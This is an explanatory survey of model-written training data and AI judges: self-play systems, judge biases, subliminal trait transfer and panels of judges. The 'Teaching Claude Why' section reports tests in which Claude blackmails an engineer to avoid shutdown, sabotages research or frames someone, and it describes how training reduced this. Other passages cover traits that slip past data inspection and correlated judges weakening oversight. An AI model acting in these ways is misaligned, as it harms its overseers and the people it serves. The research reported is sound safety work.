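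Judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to reject maths questions with missing or contradictory conditions. By the end of training, the model rejected 86% of the invalid questions in a test set, but its balanced accuracy was only 73%, so it must have accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. Even a well-calibrated judge of content can miss traits that a model passes on through harmless-looking data.

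Agreement among answers is the least reliable of the four signs of quality. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had one copy of a model write maths questions for another, and kept a question only if between three and seven of ten answers agreed. More agreement suggests that the question is too easy, and less suggests that it is ambiguous or badly posed. Without this filter, the average score on three general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

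But ambiguous questions often land in the middle of that range. For example, the question "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20. What is its area?" has no single answer. If five of ten attempts assume a square and give 25, the question passes the filter and 25 becomes its label. Li and colleagues found that in the fifth round of R-Zero's training, 39.5% of the questions were valid before filtering and only 27.6% after.

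### One model sets problems for another

R-Zero is an example of proposer-solver self-play. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same base model and take turns to train. The proposer earns a reward for writing problems that the solver can solve only some of the time, and the solver earns a reward for solving them. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder problems.

The proposer's reward for a question is

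r = 1 − 2 · |p − ½|

where p is the share of the solver's ten answers that agree with the most frequent one. As in other training on majority votes, agreement stands in for success. The reward is highest when p is one half. If five answers agree, it is 1; if seven agree, it is 1 − 2 · 0.2 = 0.6; and if all ten agree, it is 0. The target makes sense because the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 equals p(1 − p), which is largest when the two outcomes are equally common.

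Huang and colleagues also subtract a repetition penalty from each question's reward, equal to the share of the batch with similar wording. A question on which seven answers agree would earn 0.6, but if a fifth of the batch resembles it, its reward falls to 0.4.

After each round of proposer training, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. The solver then trains on those that pass the agreement filter, using its own majority answers as labels. Three rounds raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven maths tests from 42.6 to 49.1. Questions from an untrained proposer raised it only to 45.0, so much of the gain came from training the proposer to write suitable questions.

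The questions got harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's, judged against GPT-4o's answers. The accuracy of the labels fell from 79% to 63% at the same time. The average on the maths tests dropped to 46.5 in the fourth round, and smaller models peaked earlier.

R-Zero may be more useful before ordinary training than in place of it. A model trained on human-labelled problems scored 51.3 if it had first gone through two rounds of R-Zero, and 49.0 if it had not.

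### Checks from outside the model

Some self-play systems replace the vote with an external signal:

| System | What the proposer writes | What confirms the answer | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A program and an input | Running the program | A correct but pointless exercise |
| Search Self-play | A question for a given answer | Documents the proposer found | A question with several right answers |
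| Self-Guided Self-Play | A theorem in Lean | Lean's check of the proof | A provable but artificial theorem |

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model both writes the tasks and solves them. It writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then gets two of these three parts and has to supply the third. For example, if the program sorts a list and drops the first item, the input [3, 1, 2] gives the output [2, 3]. The model might have to predict [2, 3], find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program.

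The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. This rewards harder problems than R-Zero's formula does. With ten attempts at each problem, and ignoring the penalties for repetition and format, the two rewards are:

| Successes out of ten | R-Zero (agreement with the majority) | Absolute Zero (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
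| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero can favour problems that the solver rarely solves because Python guarantees that each has a right answer. But in R-Zero, a question is likely to be nonsense if hardly any of the answers to it agree.

Absolute Zero's model practised only on code, but two versions with 7 billion parameters improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points on maths tests. But a reliable check doesn't guarantee a better result. When Huang and colleagues compared Absolute Zero with R-Zero, which practises maths directly, on Qwen3-4B-Base, Absolute Zero scored about three points lower in maths.

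A check does seem necessary for stability. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) used a similar task, predicting what a program prints, and varied the proposer's and solver's rewards and the gate that admits problems to training. Checking what entered the training set mattered more than checking the reward. Without a gate that ran the programs, training collapsed irreversibly whatever the rewards were. It collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used true answers but the solver's did not.

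Outside mathematics and code, documents can help check generated questions. In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the proposer starts from an answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads to it. The model then tries to answer the question from the documents the proposer found, without searching. If it succeeds, the question is used in training, where the solver has to find the answer through its own searches.

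The proposer could exploit this check. Given five biographies, it could generate the question "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which is easy to answer from those five documents but impossible to answer from the whole of Wikipedia. Lu and colleagues therefore mixed four unrelated documents into the check. On three tests of general questions, the average score was 49.5 with no check, 58.5 with the original check and 60.0 with the unrelated documents added. On four tests that require combining facts, the averages were 36.7, 38.2 and 41.6. Adding seven unrelated documents gave lower averages than adding four, because the extra text made the checking model less reliable.

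Training both the proposer and the solver also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score more than training the solver alone. The score rose from 41.5 to 49.5 with both trained, but only to 44.2 when the proposer stayed fixed, because the solver soon mastered the kind of question the proposer wrote. The starting answers came from public question-answering datasets, and a language model decided whether each of the solver's answers matched, so the phrase "without supervision" in the paper's subtitle is somewhat overstated.

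### Invalid, repetitive and artificial problems

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that the proposer in R-Zero stagnates early in training because questions in ordinary language have no equivalent to the rules of chess, which determine which moves are legal and who has won.

Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for ten rounds to find out what goes wrong. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven maths tests peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the tenth, below the untrained model's 46.2. GPT-5.6-Sol, which they used as a judge, rated 76.5% of the proposer's questions valid in the first round, 39.5% in the fifth and 49.0% in the tenth. Even on valid questions, the majority answer was right only 2% of the time by the tenth round.

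Researchers tested whether invalid questions cause harm by training the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The original version contained 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6-Sol repaired for the second version while changing their difficulty as little as possible. The model averaged 49.9 after training on the repaired set and 46.5 after training on the original, so invalid questions are one cause of the decline, though perhaps not the only one.

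The training questions also became more repetitive. Between the first and fifth rounds, the share belonging to the five most common types rose from 17% to 69%. R-Zero's penalty did little to stop this because it compares wording, and the most common type was spread over 22 clusters. If one type made up 40% of a batch but fell into 22 equal clusters, the penalty for each question would be less than 0.02 instead of 0.4.

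The proposed remedy, R-Quest, adds two checks. The solver first learns from examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol to reject invalid questions, and the proposer then loses reward for any question that more than half of the solver's responses reject. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others from the batch, and the question earns no reward if any of them is the same task presented differently. If 10% of the batch is of the same type as the question, it passes with probability 0.9⁸ = 43%. At 30%, the probability falls to 6%.

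R-Quest's best score was 51.9, after ten rounds. Training still collapsed late when the researchers removed the validity check. Removing the novelty check led to a milder decline. Comparing each question with sixteen others reduced repetition further but lowered the scores, possibly because it also removed harder versions of familiar problems.

By the later rounds, GPT-5.6-Sol judged at least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions to be valid. This figure is less impressive than it looks because the same model also supplied the original labels, a problem that doesn't affect the maths scores.

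A proof checker prevents false labels, but it doesn't stop a model from writing useless problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a solver to prove as many of 3,323 Lean theorems as possible. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related one. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it drifted towards long statements of the form "A or B or C or D". Late in training, more than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. The solver could prove many of them, which gave it more to practise on, but it made less progress on the original theorems.

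The researchers therefore added a third role, the Guide, which scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the solver's failure rate, or zero if the theorem is too easy or never solved. A contrived theorem that scores 0.2 and is proved once in eight attempts would earn 0.2 · 0.875 = 0.175, while a clear one that scores 0.9 and is proved half the time would earn 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45.

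The system was projected to eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, compared with about 60% for reinforcement learning without self-play. The gain from the Guide is small, since the projections vary by about 1.1%, but the full system was also ahead throughout training. Two simpler designs did worse. A frozen proposer soon ran out of problems the solver could learn from, and a proposer that never saw the unsolved theorems gave no benefit.

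After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model. But the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the smaller one had trained on them throughout.

The Guide started from the same model as the solver and the proposer, but its criteria for artificial theorems came from human feedback. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long trial run, noted their flaws and added instructions to the Guide's prompt to mark such theorems down.

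A solver can also stall the system by becoming too consistent. With one common training algorithm, the solver soon proved a given theorem either every time or never. The proposer got no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

### Teaching Claude Why

Model-written data can also change how a model behaves, and the choice of filter matters just as much there. In 2025, Anthropic published tests of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which Claude acts as an agent in a fictional setting and has a chance to pursue its goal unethically, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases across three such tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime).

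Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests, and a judge kept only the responses in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts (30 million tokens) lowered the rate of unethical choices on the tests only to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's RLHF preference model instead worked even less well, probably because that model evaluated such situations poorly.

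Next, the researchers added instructions to the prompt while Claude wrote its responses, such as to be transparent or to respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The responses now explained why the unethical option was wrong, whereas earlier responses had often avoided it without explanation. The best set of instructions lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

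Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from examples of good reasoning than from examples of good conduct. The first attempt's result was also weak for the simpler reason that Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the tests, so filtering for good behaviour mostly kept responses the model would have given anyway. Changing the prompt can produce better responses than the model would otherwise give, which filtering cannot do.

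The most efficient dataset didn't resemble the tests at all. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the data in six steps:

1. Anthropic's constitution is split into sections that different prompts can address.
2. For a section, Claude invents a difficult situation with fairly high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafts the prompt, including the user's message.
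4. Claude reviews and rewrites the prompt. The guidance for this step warns, for instance, that real users rarely introduce themselves by name or explain everything in neat paragraphs.
5. Claude writes a first response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude rereads the whole exchange next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit it as closely as possible.

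In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold because people who know the grid need to be involved in the decision. It suggests automating only reversible, low-impact measures and asks whether the approval process could be faster.

Just 3 million tokens of such dialogues worked as well as the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios:

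| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered by a judge | 15% |
| The same, written with added instructions | about 3% |
| A larger set of these (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice dialogues (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice dialogues without step 4 | 2% |
| Advice dialogues without step 6 | 19% |

Almost all of the effect depended on the final rewrite, which resembles the revision stage of Constitutional AI. Without that rewrite, the instruction added in step 5 achieved little, which is odd because similar instructions had worked well on the test-like scenarios.

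Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote this data and learnt from it. It had the text of the constitution while rewriting, but not during the tests. The training therefore gave the model a written standard applied to many cases, which it had lacked.

The model trained on the advice dialogues also did better on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour than the models trained on either set of test-like scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. So training a model on scenarios close to a test can hide a problem that the test was meant to reveal.

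Anthropic also had Claude write documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. To avoid repetition, Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, then several subtypes of each, and then wrote the texts. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt not to use names it tends to overuse, such as Chen and Sarah. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

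All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, mostly the mid-sized Sonnet and small Haiku. The models in the experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they can't have read about it, but they may have recognised some situations as artificial. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results, and that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on these tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in situations the tests don't cover.

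## Which biases do model judges have, and do they reach the trained model?

A model that writes training data or grades answers can pass on its own habits to the trained model, along with the behavior the training was meant to teach. A judge is biased if its verdicts consistently depart from a stated standard in one direction.

Whether a judge counts as biased depends on the standard it is compared with. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, and a judge does the same. The judge has no length bias relative to human preference, but it does relative to accuracy. Researchers compare judges with a human majority, an answer key, a program's result or the verdicts of other models. Other models are the weakest standard, because they may share the judge's bias.

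### Length

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. Liu, Harrington and colleagues measured what this does to a policy in *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 paper that happens to share its title with the 2024 study of grading against a reference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical rubrics, changing only the judge:

| Judge used in training | Average answer (characters) | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
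|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% |

Answers got longer with every judge, perhaps partly because rubrics like these mostly list things to include. But every run used the same rubrics, so the large differences between judges probably reflect the judges' own preferences.

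The length penalty did not reduce quality. The policy scored 31.4% on HealthBench with the penalty and 29.6% without it. However, that test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored only 20.8% under this limit, but 32.2% on a larger set of questions with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

Judging each pair in both orders can average out position bias, but it does not reduce length bias, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap.

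### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. The early evidence comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which used news summaries. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), leading models in that study could recognise their own summaries and favoured them. Models that were better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly, and fine-tuning increased both recognition and preference.

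The difficulty is that a judge may favour its own answer because the answer is better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compared each judge's choices with those of three uninvolved models, which they called gold judges. Their measure, the DBG score, is

DBG = E[σ(δ + b)] − E[σ(δ)]

Here δ is the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and the other model's, b is how much the judge overrates its own answer, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. In practice, the first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer, and the second is the share in which the gold judges pick that same answer.

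The correction can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. When the choice was between answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the gold judges chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, Qwen chose them 52.3% of the time, and Llama chose them 50.0% of the time. Qwen chose its own answers less often than the gold judges did, so by their standard it underrated them, although a comparison with Llama alone would suggest mild self-preference.

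DBG scores are hard to compare across pairs of models, because the same bias has a larger effect when the answers are close in quality. If the bias b is 0.5 and the answers are equally good, the judge picks its own answer 62% of the time instead of 50%. If its own answer is three points better, the share rises only from 95% to 97%. The gold judges are also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

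Small models had by far the highest DBG scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. But a weak model that can't tell good answers from bad ones will also get a high score, even if it has no preference for its own answers. Suppose the gold judges prefer its answers 8% of the time. If the model picks at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and score 42 points.

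### What is left after a control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for such mistakes. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and measured how likely the judge was to choose it anyway. Then they replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative, and measured the probability again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

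The standard was an answer key or a program for maths, code and multiple-choice questions, and other models' verdicts for open-ended tasks. The table shows some of the results:

| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths (MATH-500) | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
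| Gemma 2 27B, maths (MATH-500) | 42.7% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths (MATH-500) | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, ordinary judging mistakes accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a significant effect once these mistakes were accounted for. On the two sets of news articles from the 2024 paper, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose their own worse summaries less often than they chose other models' worse summaries.

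The remaining 10.4% is an average, and some judges are far above it. Larger Qwen2.5 models clearly preferred their own answers even on questions with a single right answer. However, the figures for strong models rest on few cases because these models give few wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave only 20 on MATH-500. The control may also hide some of the bias. If a judge favours answers that resemble its own, it will also give some undeserved credit to similar models' answers, and the subtraction removes that part of the bias from the estimate.

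*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference using only pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. The study also excluded any judge that picked the better answer in fewer than 80% of clear-cut cases. Among the remaining judges, more capable models were often no fairer, and some were more biased. The apparent advantage of large models in the DBG scores is therefore probably due in large part to the poor judgement of small ones.

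Judges can favor their own answers even when they grade against a detailed rubric. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on criteria that a program can check, such as formatting instructions. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the answer was their own. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 20% of another model's failures would pass more than 30% of its own. On the medical rubrics of HealthBench, whose criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

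### Judges and their students

Self-preference doesn't automatically distort training. In GRPO, all the answers in a group come from the same policy. If the judge scores each of them 0.1 too high, the group's average also rises by 0.1 and no answer gains an advantage. A bias steers the policy only if it favours some answers in the group over others, for example those in a certain style. Self-preference does more direct harm when a judge compares answers from different models, whether to build a preference dataset or to decide which model is best.

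Training one model on another's answers can also create a form of self-preference between them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged their students against one another on two benchmarks of general requests.

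For each student, the researchers calculated the percentage by which the win rate from its own teacher exceeded the average of the win rates from the two teachers. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' percentages. It was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, as would happen if each student won about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other.

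The score was between 16% and 28% for every pair that included Gemini, but close to zero for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama. Leakage therefore doesn't occur with every pair, and it may depend on how much the two teachers' styles differ. The score compares the judges only with each other, so it can't show which is closer to human opinion.

Leakage also depended on how the judge and the source of the data were related:

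| Relation between data source and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source had itself learnt from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was much lower, at 5.2%, when the students learnt from the teachers' preferences through DPO instead of imitating their answers. This is good news for model feedback, and it makes sense, because a whole answer carries much more of a model's style than a choice between two answers does.

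Judges favoured their students without being able to recognise their answers. GPT-4o, for instance, identified its student's answers in 52% of pairs, about as often as by guessing. Yet a small classifier trained on the students' answers could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left recognisable traces. When another model rewrote the answers to remove differences in style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising format reduced it by nearly as much, and changing the wording by slightly less.

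### Traits in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a kind of transfer that, unlike the transfer of style, is not visible in the text. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removed anything other than numbers and separators. After training on 10,000 of these lists, a student model was often more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

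The effect depends heavily on the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. Developers set the capacity of this addition by choosing a number called the rank. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After LoRA training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Across the animals tested, the effect disappeared when training changed all the model's weights.

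Transfer also depends on context. The 50.4% applies when the opening instruction is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" in both training and the test. Without that instruction in the test, the figure fell to 12.9%. When the instruction called the model ChatGPT in both, the figure reached 97.9%. Preferences for dolphins did not transfer, and no preference transferred to Llama 3.1.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, but their evidence comes from small open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) rules out the simpler explanation that the preference is a side effect of the student model getting worse overall. In the small base model Pythia-160M, students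 that acquired the teacher's preference also became worse at modelling language, but control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers deteriorated in much the same way without acquiring the preference.

Inspecting the data offers limited protection. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher has a preference for a target such as the United Kingdom. The student can still acquire this preference even when a judge given the target searches the data for subtle signs of it.

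### Can a trait travel through scores alone?

In all these experiments the student reads text that the teacher wrote, whereas a judge in reinforcement learning supplies only scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether scores alone can pass a judge's preference to the student. Two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers and were trained on a judge's scores with GRPO for 80 steps. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that had been given a favourite animal. Each run was compared with a matching run in which the judge preferred a different animal.

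The student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the transfer stopped.

To a first approximation, the effect of one update on the student's preference is the covariance between the judge's score for a text and how much reinforcing that text raises the probability of the animal's name. The judges gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, naming an animal in the judge's instructions shifted its scores towards larger or smaller values. This shift mostly remained when "You hate" replaced "You love", so much of the signal came from the presence of the animal's name rather than from any liking for the animal.

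The shifts were small. A mid-sized one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings the animals the student named hardly changed. The reward was also unusual because it was based on the probability the judge assigned to the text, which may pass on more of a judge's quirks than a rating against a rubric would. But when Kim and Choi used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, those traits reached the students' answers in some settings.

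No transfer of hidden traits was detected when the judge and the policy came from different model families. Developers can therefore reduce this risk by choosing a judge unrelated to the policy, which should also limit preference leakage.

### Do more judges help?

A panel of several judges is a common remedy for the biases of a single one, according to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). The case for it is simple arithmetic. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

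0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. If they behave identically on half the questions and independently on the rest, it is right 84.8% of the time.

The errors of real models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with an answer key. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13%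 for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

A judge without a reference answer marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also underrates stronger models, because it can't credit them for right answers to questions it would have got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity between models in a way that allows for their accuracy:

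similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

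Goel and colleagues had nine model judges mark other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' true accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Yet the smaller Qwen model scored only 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test, while the Llama model scored 51%. A judge can therefore be biased even when it never marks its own answers. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

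### How many votes a panel is worth

The value of a panel can be expressed as a number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is worth k votes when φ is 0 and one vote when φ is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. On one dataset, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6.

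| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Shortfall from independent voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points |

Giving more weight to better judges, or using statistical models of each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the shortfall. When all nine judges agreed on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

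These datasets deliberately include sentences that people interpret differently, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But a test with ordinary preference pairs gave a similar result, with nine judges worth 2.0 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 votes. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

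A panel of judges can reduce a bias that only one member has. Pombal and colleagues found that using several judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it, as one would expect if only one of the judges wrote the answer.

### Using disagreement in the reward

If agreement between judges says little, disagreement may be more informative. In October 2026, *Judging the Judges* introduced RaRE, a method that uses it during training. Two judges each rate an answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric. RaRE reads each judge's probabilities for the five ratings and calculates their average and variance. It then weights each judge's average by

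confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge rates an answer 4 with full confidence, and the other is evenly split between 2 and 4. Their averages are 4 and 3, their variances 0 and 1, and their weights 1 and 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 1.5) / 1.5 = 3.67, which is slightly closer to the confident judge's 4 than the plain average of 3.5 is. RaRE divides the combined rating by 5 to get the reward.

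If the two ratings differ by more than a threshold, RaRE instead gives the answer the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages it. The threshold in the medical runs was 1.2 points, so a firm 4 from one judge and a firm 2 from the other would exclude the answer from the update.

| Reward for the medical policy | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9% |
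| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8% |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| Both, weighted, with disagreements left out | 36.4% |

Combining the judges helped only when training left out the answers they disagreed about. In science, the same method scored 41.2% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 40.6% for the best single judge, which is not a significant difference.

The medical result may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold using questions from HealthBench itself. The choice of threshold made a large difference in a test with another pair of judges, where 1.2 points gave 33.0%, 1.4 points gave 27.3%, and no threshold gave 31.4%. GPT-4o-mini also both served as a training judge and graded the test answers, although RaRE still came first when an unrelated model regraded them.

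Disagreement can't reveal a bias that both judges share. If both reward length, they will agree on the long answers and RaRE will keep them. RaRE can also discard an answer because one judge detected a danger that the other missed.

### Correcting a single judge

Other corrections try to make one judge fairer:

| Correction | Effect on the bias | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting both answers in the same style (Chen and colleagues) | DBG score of the base model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points | Another model has to rewrite every answer |
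| Comparing answers on separate qualities (Yang and colleagues) | Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average | More than two-thirds remained |
| Changing the judge's internal activations (Barzdukas and colleagues) | Reversed up to 97% of unjustified choices of its own summary | Also reversed many justified ones |

The third correction adds a fixed vector to the judge's activations to steer it away from its own answers. Barzdukas and colleagues tested four versions, and three of them corrected 97% of the unjustified choices, in which the judge had wrongly preferred its own summary. They also overturned between 47% and 93% of the choices in which that preference was justified, so they partly replaced one bias with the opposite one. Fine-tuning the judge with DPO corrected 49% of the unjustified choices and overturned 11% of the justified ones. Reminding the judge of its bias in the prompt corrected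 none.

Li, Sun and colleagues used human verdicts to test corrections for preference leakage. The judge was GPT-4, and some of the answers came from models that had learnt from it, such as Vicuna. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured such a model than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without correction and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned first. It rose to 18.7 when another model paraphrased the answers, even though rewriting had reduced leakage in the earlier experiment. The most effective method estimated GPT-4's bias on a separate set of examples and adjusted its scores accordingly, which cut the difference to 7.3 points.

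## Is it circular to train a model on its own judgement?

The most effective correction for preference leakage estimated GPT-4's bias from human verdicts. A model that trains only on its own verdicts has nothing to compare them with, which is why critics call such training circular.

### The objection and the reply

Let H be something the model should learn, such as which of two replies people prefer or when a bridge opened. Let M be the model as it stands and L a label computed only from M's outputs. Whatever L reveals about H has to come from M, so

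I(H; L | M) = 0 and I(H; L) ≤ I(H; M)

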